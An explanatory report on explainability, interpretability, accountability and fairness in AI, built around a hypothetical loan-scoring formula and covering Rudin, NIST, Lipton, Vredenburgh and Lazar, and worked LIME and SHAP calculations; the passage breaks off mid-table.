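# Explainability, interpretability and accountability as preconditions for fair and trustworthy AI

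## What it means to explain, interpret and answer for an AI decision

Legislators, standards bodies and researchers want explainability, interpretability and accountability from artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose outputs affect people. Roughly, a system is explainable if someone can give an account of its outputs, and interpretable if a person can follow its workings. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the result. Interest in the subject goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, as Broniatowski notes in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and it revived as complex models fitted to large datasets spread through society. Many laws and guidelines treat all three as preconditions for an AI system to be fair or deserve trust. How good that view is depends partly on what the terms mean, and authors use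 them in conflicting ways.

### One refused loan

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a short formula. Each €1,000 of income adds 1 point, and each missed payment subtracts 15. An applicant who has missed at least one payment and lives in a postcode the lender has flagged loses another 20. The lender approves anyone with 20 points or more.

One applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and lives in a flagged postcode. The score is 40 − 15 − 20 = 5, and the lender refuses the loan. Other applicants on the same income would get these results:

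| Missed payments | Postcode not flagged | Postcode flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, approved | 40, approved |
| 1 | 25, approved | 5, refused |
| 2 | 10, refused | −10, refused |

The flag counts against an applicant only if they have also missed a payment, and for this applicant the combination is decisive.

Anyone can check this on paper if the lender publishes the formula. If the lender keeps it secret, the applicant knows only what went into the form and that the application was rejected. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that is proprietary. A few lines of arithmetic can therefore be readable to the lender's staff but opaque to the applicant.

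### Rival uses of "interpretable" and "explainable"

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. They might limit it to a handful of inputs, or require that a higher income never lowers the score. An explanation, for Rudin, is a second model built afterwards to imitate a black box. The loan formula is interpretable in this sense and needs no explanation. If the lender replaced it with a large neural network and an analyst fitted a simple rule to the network's decisions, the rule would be an explanation and the network would still be a black box.

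The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two terms differently. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, or "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's purpose, or "why". The chapter refers readers to Broniatowski's report, also published by NIST, which uses a car's "check engine" light as an example. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. Broniatowski separates the two on psychological grounds, arguing that people prefer to base decisions on the simplest representation that still makes a meaningful distinction. A developer fixing a fault may therefore want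 the coefficients, while a rejected tenant wants to hear that the problem is a missing rental history.

In the loan example, an explanation in NIST's sense would be the calculation that results in 5. An interpretation would be something like "the lender considers you a poor risk because you missed a payment, and a clean record would change that".

NIST's use of "explanation" and "interpretation" is nearly the reverse of Rudin's. Publishing the formula shows that the model is interpretable in Rudin's sense, but for NIST it supplies an explanation, and the applicant may still lack an interpretation. Suppose a law demanded "interpretable" credit models. A lender with a large neural network would fail on Rudin's reading, but might pass on NIST's by sending each applicant a clear letter about what the refusal meant, even if nobody could follow the network.

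NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice in June 2026 that the framework was being revised, and in August the online copy of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described a new version as in progress. That copy includes a July 2025 White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention explainability or interpretability; the passages on fairness look more likely to change. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework under its old name after an update on 30 September 2026. (The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, as the bank regulator OCC (2026) explains with reference to an executive order.) The 2023 definitions were therefore still current as of that autumn.

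Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, keeps "interpretability" as the umbrella word and divides what lies under it into transparency, which is about how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is about whatever else one can learn from it. Transparency comes at three levels:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole of it and step through the calculation in reasonable time.
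- It is *decomposable* if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency* belongs to the training procedure, and holds if, say, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

The loan formula is clearly simulatable. Whether it is decomposable is less clear, because someone created the "flagged postcode" input, and the formula does not show who drew up the list or what data they used. It also does not show how the lender arrived at 15 and 20.

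Lipton concludes from these distinctions that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A compact neural network can be easier to follow than a very long rule list or a very deep decision tree. The loan formula is readable with three terms but would not be with three thousand. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels, caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, and calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

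Many authors do not distinguish between explainability and interpretability. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the two words interchangeably and say so in a footnote. Broniatowski concedes that this is common in computer science.

From here on, this report uses Rudin's definitions. An *interpretable model* is simple or constrained enough that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. An *opaque model* is one whose computation is secret or too complex to follow. Using different names for the model and the account of it lets us ask whether they agree. Lipton's vocabulary would preserve this distinction about as well, but treating the terms as synonyms would lose it.

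Rudin's vocabulary has no term for NIST's concern, whether the applicant learns what the refusal means, and it leaves open who must be able to follow the model. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes a definition from Rudin's work relative to a particular person, called the judge, and accepts that two judges may disagree about the same model. A designer's claim that a model is interpretable also does not make it so. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, a component of language models that records how much weight each word receives. Researchers had presented it as interpretable by design, but later tests cast doubt on whether those weights reflect how the model reaches its output. Rudin also argues that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models, but one can adopt the vocabulary without accepting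 that claim.

### Faithful, plausible, local, global

An explanation of a model's output can be wrong. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it accurately describes what caused the output, and its *plausibility* is the degree to which it convinces a human reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct.

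Suppose the lender writes, "Your existing debts are too high for your income." This explanation is unfaithful because debt is not an input to the score, yet most people would accept it. The faithful explanation is that a first missed payment lowers the score by 15 points in some postcodes and 35 in others, which sounds arbitrary and would probably convince fewer people.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. They also argue that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

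An explanation can help people do their job without reflecting how the model works, so helpfulness is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the silly-looking highlights would alert them to mistakes. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its outputs. The case is fictional and extreme, but the same reasoning applies to any correlation, however slight, between how good an explanation looks and whether the model is right.

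Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model. One common method is erasure, which removes the input that the explanation names and checks whether the output changes. Removing the postcode flag raises the applicant's score from 5 to 25, while changing the applicant's debts has no effect, which shows that the letter's explanation is unfaithful. Comparing decisions alone provides weaker evidence. An analyst might build a second model that uses average local rents instead of the flagged list and reproduces all the lender's decisions. Researchers would say that this model has high *fidelity*, meaning agreement in outputs, but it would still name an input that the lender never used. Rudin warns about this kind of mismatch.

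Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so for some inputs it will not match the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right, but it makes legal standards harder to draft, because the drafters must decide how much faithfulness is enough.

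Explanations also differ in scope: a *local* explanation covers one decision, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, often as an average. The two can differ sharply in the loan case, where the flag lowered this applicant's score by 20 points. If one in ten applicants from flagged postcodes has missed a payment, the flag lowers their scores by only 2 points on average, even though nine lose nothing and the tenth loses 20. A reader who generalises from the local explanation would instead overestimate the flag's effect, because a neighbour with a clean record loses nothing. Lipton raises the same concern about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an output, because changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

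### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards something, while *trustworthiness* is whether that thing deserves to be trusted. The applicant may trust a lender that cheats or distrust one that does not.

"Trust in AI" can mean many things. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, analysed a collection of texts on the subject and sorted them by who is trusting, in what, and on what basis. In the loan case, the person trusting might be the loan officer who uses the score, the applicant who is subject to it, or the regulator who oversees it. They might trust the formula, the lender as an organisation, or the courts and laws that keep lenders in check. An explanation of the formula bears most directly on trust in the formula. An applicant who is sure that the ombudsman would catch a bad lender may not need that explanation.

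Lipton further argues that if trust in a model is only confidence that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Interpretability is useful only if trust means something more. Trust might mean confidence that the model serves the goals people care about, where those differ from what its designers could measure. An accurate forecast of crime rates, for example, might still send police back to neighbourhoods that they already over-police. Trust might also mean being comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which decisions the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a lending model makes mistakes on applications that a loan officer would have judged correctly, there is a reason to keep the officer.

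NIST's even broader notion of trustworthiness covers validity, safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, interpretability, privacy and fairness. The agency warns that a system is only as trustworthy as the weakest of these.

The aim is *appropriate reliance* on an AI system, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. More trust is therefore not a success in itself. Knowles and colleagues describe people who defer to a machine when in doubt, and people who abandon an algorithm after an error they would have forgiven in a human.

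### Accountability

Much of the literature now uses the definition of accountability that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

In the loan case, the actor is the lender or a named manager there. The forum could be a court, a financial ombudsman, a regulator or the lender's own board. The formula cannot be the actor because it cannot justify itself to anyone and a penalty would have no effect on it.

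Bovens's definition clearly separates accountability from transparency. A lender that publishes its formula on a website but ignores every letter about it is transparent but not accountable. It is harder to classify a lender whose model nobody understands but which a regulator can question and fine. That lender faces a forum and consequences, but whether it can give a real justification depends on what the forum will accept. An ombudsman looking at one refusal probably wants the reasons for it, while a regulator might settle for figures on whom the lender refuses and how often it is wrong. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, but its idea of transparency includes design decisions, training data and who made which choice when, and a lender could disclose much of that even for an opaque model.

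The meaning of "accountability" has also shifted, and Jacovi and Goldberg found a paper that used it to mean roughly faithfulness. A faithful explanation may help a forum hold someone to account, but it doesn't create the forum.

### Fairness in numbers

*Group fairness* is equality between groups in some measured rate. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
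|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 points |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 45 of 50 (90%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 10 points |

The 20-point gap violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. The 10-point gap violates equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. A lender can satisfy one measure without satisfying the other. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 50 and the 45 who would repay, which closes the second gap but leaves an approval gap of 5 points. The lender could close that gap too only by refusing some people who would repay or approving some who would not.

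In the same figures, however, approved applicants in group B are more likely to repay than those in group A. Of the 40 approved in group B, 36 would repay (90%), compared with 45 of the 60 approved in group A (75%). This may be a sign that the lender holds group B to a stricter standard. In practice, a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the 10-point gap is much harder to measure than the 20-point one.

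The loan formula alone does not determine any of these percentages, because they also depend on who applies. Leblanc similarly argues that seeing exactly how a model uses its inputs does not establish that it is fair, because harmless-looking inputs can carry information about sensitive traits. Such an input is called a *proxy*, the standard example being a postcode that correlates with race.

*Individual fairness* means treating similar people similarly, an idea that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed mathematically in 2012. Two applicants who each earn €40,000 and have each missed one payment score 25 and 5 if only one of them lives in a flagged postcode. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the two are alike as borrowers, which arithmetic cannot determine. Someone has to decide whether a person's postcode is a legitimate reason to treat a missed payment more harshly.

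*Procedural fairness* concerns how the lender reaches the decision, rather than the result. Suppose the missed payment never happened and a clerk entered it by mistake. The error lowers the applicant's score by 35 points, from 40 to 5, and the lender refuses the loan. If the applicant cannot see or correct the record, the procedure is unfair, even if the applicant would have defaulted anyway, making the refusal correct by luck, and even if the lender's group statistics look perfect.

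### How generative models differ

The loan formula takes three inputs with plain meanings and returns one number, which the lender compares with 20. A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, computes open-ended text or images from a prompt using a vast number of internal parameters, and the same prompt can produce different outputs. Often many answers are acceptable and no later event, like a repayment, shows which were right, so counts such as 45 of 50 are harder to obtain. A language model can also write out reasons for its output on request, but those reasons are themselves generated text and can be plausible without being faithful to how the model computed the output.

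US bank supervision already reflects the difference. Under the OCC's 2026 guidance, the existing rules for model risk still cover conventional credit scores, while examiners have a separate framework mainly for generative systems and "agentic" ones, which take actions as well as produce outputs.

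## The argument that a decision must be understandable to be fair and trusted

The philosopher Robbins points out that Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the drafters of the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines have all adopted some version of the principle that AI should be explicable. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, call explainability "an essential foundation for every pillar" of responsible AI, whereas other reviews list it as one pillar alongside others such as fairness, privacy and safety. Their evidence is a review of studies in which explanation methods helped people assess a system's fairness, robustness or safety. Such studies can show that explanations help, but not that they are necessary. Defenders have offered three further arguments that they are necessary, one about knowledge, one about respect and one about trust.

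### Faults that stay hidden

The argument about knowledge runs roughly as follows:

1. A model fitted to past data may rely on a protected trait, a proxy or a misleading pattern without its developers knowing.
2. Decisions that rest on such things are unfair or dangerous, even if the model does well in tests.
3. Developers can find and repair the fault only if they can see how the model works.
4. So nobody can vouch for a model whose workings they cannot see.

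The standard example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, including one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

In the data, asthmatics with pneumonia were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) explains that doctors considered them to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die with this treatment and 20% without it, compared with 10% of other patients. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk is accurate, and a test on further records from the same hospitals will confirm it. But a hospital that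 sends asthmatics home because of their low score raises their risk to 20%. The plan was to send low-risk patients home, according to the abstract of Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

The team judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) presents this kind of choice as a trade-off in which more accurate models are usually less intelligible.

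The example supports premise 3 less directly than people often assume. The researchers found the asthma pattern in a different model and inferred that the neural network had probably learned it too. They could then have tested this suspicion without seeing the network's workings, by entering the same patient's data with and without asthma and comparing the scores. So premise 3 is too strong for faults that somebody already suspects.

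Caruana's deeper worry is about the others. Even if the team could remove the asthma problem from the network, what other bad patterns might it contain that the rule-learning method had missed? A doctor reading a list of rules can stop at an odd one without having thought of it beforehand. (The doctor's knowledge matters as much as the list. A reader who knew nothing about asthma might have let the rule pass.)

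One could instead judge a model's reliability by its track record, regardless of whether the model is opaque. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes this as the standard approach in machine learning. It assumes that future cases resemble the test data, but the pneumonia project would have broken that assumption by changing how asthmatics were treated. A trial that withheld the usual care from asthmatics would have exposed the problem, but Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. Huang and Grote also report that some philosophers see explanations as a sanity check and prefer remedies such as cleaning the data or detecting unusual inputs. Those remedies might not have worked here, because the asthmatics in the records were real patients and much like those who would come later.

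### Reasons owed to the people affected

The argument about respect has two premises: institutions owe reasons to the people whose lives they shape, and an institution relying on a system nobody understands has no adequate reasons to give. The conclusion is that such an institution wrongs people even when the model has no fault and its decisions are correct.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the best-known version of this argument. It concerns a moral right that does not depend on what the law provides. One of its examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

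Vredenburgh thinks that people in this position lack *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, to adjust one's conduct to them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. The interest in informed self-advocacy must meet three conditions to ground a right, which Vredenburgh develops from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights.

The interest must first be weighty, widespread and under threat. Vredenburgh argues that it meets these conditions, at least in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. For instance, punishing someone is legitimate only if they had the opportunity to obey the rule.

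Explanations must also protect the interest better than the alternatives do. Kyle Behm's case is an apparent counterexample. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and this evidence was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, though nobody ever explained the rejections. Vredenburgh asks us to consider applicants whose fathers are not lawyers. An applicant who learns that they were rejected because of their credit score probably doesn't know that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. To contest the decision, they need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

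Finally, the cost must be tolerable, and Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about this. Simple explanations may leave out what matters, while detailed ones are useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert, and tailoring them to each person would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh's solution is to require less detail. Institutions owe people the high-level rules, the main reasons for them, and general information about what causes the outcomes that the rules reward. They should also provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. The lender in the loan example would have to disclose the points, defend the postcode flag and tell applicants what generally helps people to repay.

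This is a much weaker demand than requiring every model to be interpretable. Vredenburgh allows an institution to use a complex algorithm and state its rules through a simpler model, which is a post-hoc explanation. The right rules out opaque procedures only when the stakes are high, the decision distributes harms or entitlements, and people would have no opportunity to learn how to comply. Vredenburgh also accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful for self-advocacy, so it matters how approximate the simpler model can be, but she sets no threshold.

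Other philosophers think self-advocacy is the wrong foundation, or only part of it. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) appeal instead to duties of consideration, which concern how a decision-maker takes a person into account. They hold that these duties are both epistemic and practical, and that using automated systems sometimes violates them. On the epistemic side, they discuss accuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence. On this view, a lender could presumably wrong an applicant who has no interest in appealing or reapplying, because the wrong lies in how the lender reached its judgement.

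Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community. Besides having good aims, those who govern must follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide, and citizens must be able to tell whether they do. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, neither of you can establish that the constable has any authority. Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to confer it.

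An opaque decision system creates a similar problem. To remedy it, a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out what rules and evidence the system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, how easily its results would change, and who authorised it, without having to follow the mathematics. Human officials can answer such questions without anyone reading their minds. It is usually enough that those in power could explain the system if asked, even if they do not explain each decision.

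Lazar and Vredenburgh disagree about cases where an institution reaches the right decision by an illegitimate process. Lazar thinks the person concerned will often have no valid complaint, but the rest of the community clearly does.

Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) also looks for something more basic than self-advocacy, according to Huang and Grote, and holds that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. This conflicts with Huang and Grote's own view that justification concerns the use of the model as a whole. Dishaw also asks for more than Lazar or Vredenburgh usually do. If the lender published its formula and publicly defended the list of flagged postcodes, that might satisfy Lazar, provided one lender among many counts as governing at all. Dishaw would still want the lender to tell the applicant why it refused this particular loan.

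Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. The versions of the right they consider include a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, and a right based on public reason, the idea that public decisions must be justifiable by principles that citizens share. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that automated systems may be unable to provide. A defender of the right could accept this and conclude that institutions should not use those systems for serious decisions. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that common forms of explanation leave the public dependent on experts. Vredenburgh's free advisers would make explanations easier to use but would not remove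 that dependence.

### Grounds for trust

The third argument is that trust is warranted only if a person has grounds for it, and that an opaque system does not provide one such ground, the reasons behind its decisions. If there are other grounds, the argument does not show that a decision must be understandable to warrant trust.

In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) take from earlier work two conditions under which explanations could support trust. The user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers acceptable. An unfaithful explanation fails the first condition, while the asthma rule fails the second, so a doctor who understood the rule would rightly trust the model less. Mattioli and colleagues also argue that justified use does not require explainability, because a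 tool needs no justification of its own as long as its use is justified.

The obvious counterexample comes from medicine, where most people would prefer a treatment that trials have shown to work better, even if nobody knows why, to a worse one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is special because researchers can measure results in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors' and patients' interests are aligned. Pre-trial detention often lacks all three features. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts rearrest, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar's reply is convincing about detention, but it also implies that people can reasonably trust a decision they don't understand when they have other good enough grounds.

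### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful

"Precondition" suggests that understanding is necessary, but people also use the word for weaker and stronger claims. Each would take different evidence to defeat.

| Claim | Meaning | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | No system is fair or deserves trust unless people can understand it | One opaque system that is fair or deserves trust |
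| Sufficient | Any system that people can understand is fair or deserves trust | One understandable system that is unfair or undeserving of trust |
| Useful | Understanding makes fairness or warranted trust more likely | Evidence that it generally makes no difference, or does harm |

If "fair" means passing a statistical test of selection rates, a model can be fair, and can be checked for fairness, without anyone understanding how it works. Vredenburgh cites a rule of thumb that US regulators use, under which a hiring procedure is suspect if it selects members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose an opaque model selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, so the model passes. If it had selected 38 women, their rate would be 76% of the men's, and regulators would have grounds to investigate.

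The argument about knowledge therefore fails in its strict form, since people can find some unfairness from results alone. Defenders can reply that a test reveals only the disparities it was designed to detect. The model might reject every woman with a career break and offset those rejections by favouring women from certain universities. An auditor who thought of career breaks could test for them too, but nobody can list every pattern in advance. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that understanding helps people find unsuspected faults and that in cases like the pneumonia project there may be no acceptable substitute for it.

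The counterexample does not undermine the argument about respect, because a rejected applicant cannot learn from a hiring rate why they were rejected. But the argument assumes that giving reasons is part of fairness, so a critic has to challenge that moral premise. Vredenburgh applies the premise flexibly, defending the practice in US discrimination law of requiring employers to justify themselves only after a troubling statistical pattern appears.

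Critics can also argue that people deserve a justification of the decision rather than an account of the model. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and contestability better than transparency does. For example, a lender might show that an applicant would almost certainly default, using evidence its model did not use. Lazar would answer that this justifies the refusal but does not show how the lender reached it or whether the lender had the authority to decide that way. This seems right for public power, but it is less clear that a private lender owes the public as much.

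Passing a test gives people some reason to trust a system, so the strict claim that a decision must be understandable to be trusted also fails. The argument still has force where results can't be observed or the institution has an interest in hiding them.

The claim that a decision is fair if people can understand it is easier to refute. Australia's "Robodebt" system, which sent out thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits, used a rule that was easy to understand but unfair. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 26. The system would then wrongly calculate that they had claimed too much.

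None of the three arguments depends on understandability being enough to make a decision fair or trusted. People can see a fault without repairing it, the reason for a decision can be bad, and understanding a bad system gives people grounds to distrust it. Vredenburgh says explicitly that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process.

The claim that understanding is useful is harder to refute, since it allows for exceptions. Testing it would require comparing explanations with what the same effort could achieve through audits, better data or appeals. Robodebt supports this claim, because people could correct mistaken debts once campaigns had publicised the averaging method, even without a detailed account of how the system had handled their own case.

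## Explaining an opaque model after it has decided

A lender may want to score applicants with a neural network even though it owes them reasons for its decisions. Vredenburgh's right to explanation allows this, and computer scientists have developed many post-hoc methods for explaining the network's outputs.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the standard case for this approach. Some tasks are too complicated for a model that people can read. To judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, for example, a model must handle a huge vocabulary and combinations such as negation, which no short list of rules can do accurately. An explanation method that only needs to run the model works on any model. A lender could therefore switch to a better network without teaching its staff to read a new kind of explanation, or compare two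 very different models in the same terms. It could also give a statistician and an applicant different explanations of the same refusal.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, add a commercial reason, companies' desire to protect their trade secrets. They also doubt that laypeople would learn much from the inside of a network with more than ten million parameters. They warn that a law requiring firms to convey a model's internal logic to the public could rule out many standard techniques.

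*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives one of the better examples of how post-hoc explanation can help. A model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. Explanations of individual predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy test had not revealed the problem, presumably because the test posts had the same pattern.

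Ribeiro and colleagues, who defend explaining opaque models after they have decided, concede that some legal or ethical settings may require exact explanations, and that an interpretable model is preferable if it is just as accurate.

### LIME

The newsgroup explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates the opaque model in the neighbourhood of one case. The procedure is roughly this:

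1. Describe the case in terms that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains.
2. Generate many variants of the case by removing or changing some of these parts.
3. Run the opaque model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the original case.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted outputs, usually a sum of a few inputs with a coefficient for each. The coefficients are the explanation.

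In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the opaque model, z is a variant and z′ is its simplified description. πₓ(z) is the variant's similarity to the original case x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses. L measures how poorly g imitates f, giving the most weight to variants close to x. For a model made of 1,000 decision trees, a laptop could process 5,000 variants in under three seconds.

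Suppose the loan formula is secret and an analyst applies LIME to the refused applicant, who earns €40,000, has missed one payment and lives in a flagged postcode. To keep the arithmetic short, the analyst holds income fixed and weights four variants of the applicant equally.

| Variant | Lender's score | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, postcode not flagged | 40 | 45 |
| No missed payment, postcode flagged | 40 | 35 |
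| One missed payment, postcode not flagged | 25 | 20 |
| One missed payment, postcode flagged (the applicant) | 5 | 10 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 45 and subtracts 25 for a missed payment and 10 for a flagged postcode. The lender approves anyone with 20 points or more, so the sum gets the decision right in all four cases. But every score is off by 5 points, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce a penalty that depends on a combination.

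The postcode flag lowers the score by 20 points among variants with a missed payment and has no effect among the others, and LIME averages the two effects. If missed payments and postcodes vary independently across the variants, the flag's coefficient is −20 times the weighted share of variants with a missed payment. That share is one half here, which gives −10. An analyst who samples closer to the applicant might keep the missed payment in 90% of the variants and get −18. Another might sample from applicants in general, of whom 10% have missed a payment, and get −2.

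The same difficulty arises with language. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a network had classified "This is not bad" as positive, LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only their combination led to the positive classification.

LIME usually draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same applicant may not produce exactly the same explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

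### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME is a *feature attribution* method, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed another, SHAP, based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for a given person and some reference output.

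The reference is an applicant with €50,000, no missed payments and an unflagged postcode, who scores 50. The refused applicant scores 5, so the calculation has to divide 45 lost points among the three inputs. It starts from the reference applicant, changes one input at a time to the refused applicant's value, and records how far the score moves each time. The effect of each change can depend on which inputs have already been changed, so the calculation averages each input's effect over all six possible orders.

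| Order of changes | Income | Missed payment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payment, postcode | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Income, postcode, payment | −10 | −35 | 0 |
| Payment, income, postcode | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Payment, postcode, income | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Postcode, income, payment | −10 | −35 | 0 |
| Postcode, payment, income | −10 | −35 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−10** | **−25** | **−10** |

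The general formula for the share of input i, when there are n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i. The postcode flag changes the output, by −20, only when S includes the missed payment. S contains the payment alone in one sixth of the orders and both payment and income in one third, so the postcode's share is −20 × (1/6 + 1/3) = −10.

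What recommends SHAP over its rivals is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that explain an output as a base value plus a share for each input, and they ask for three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the shares add up to the model's actual output, as in 50 − 10 − 25 − 10 = 5.
- *Missingness*: an input that is absent from the case gets no share.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

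Only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME with its usual settings violates local accuracy, consistency or both. The estimate of 10 for an applicant who scored 5 is a small example.

The theorem does not settle what to compare the applicant with. The postcode's share depends heavily on that choice:

| Reference applicant, earning €50,000 | Income | Missed payment | Postcode |
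|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, not flagged | −10 | −25 | −10 |
| One missed payment, not flagged | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| No missed payment, flagged | −10 | −35 | 0 |

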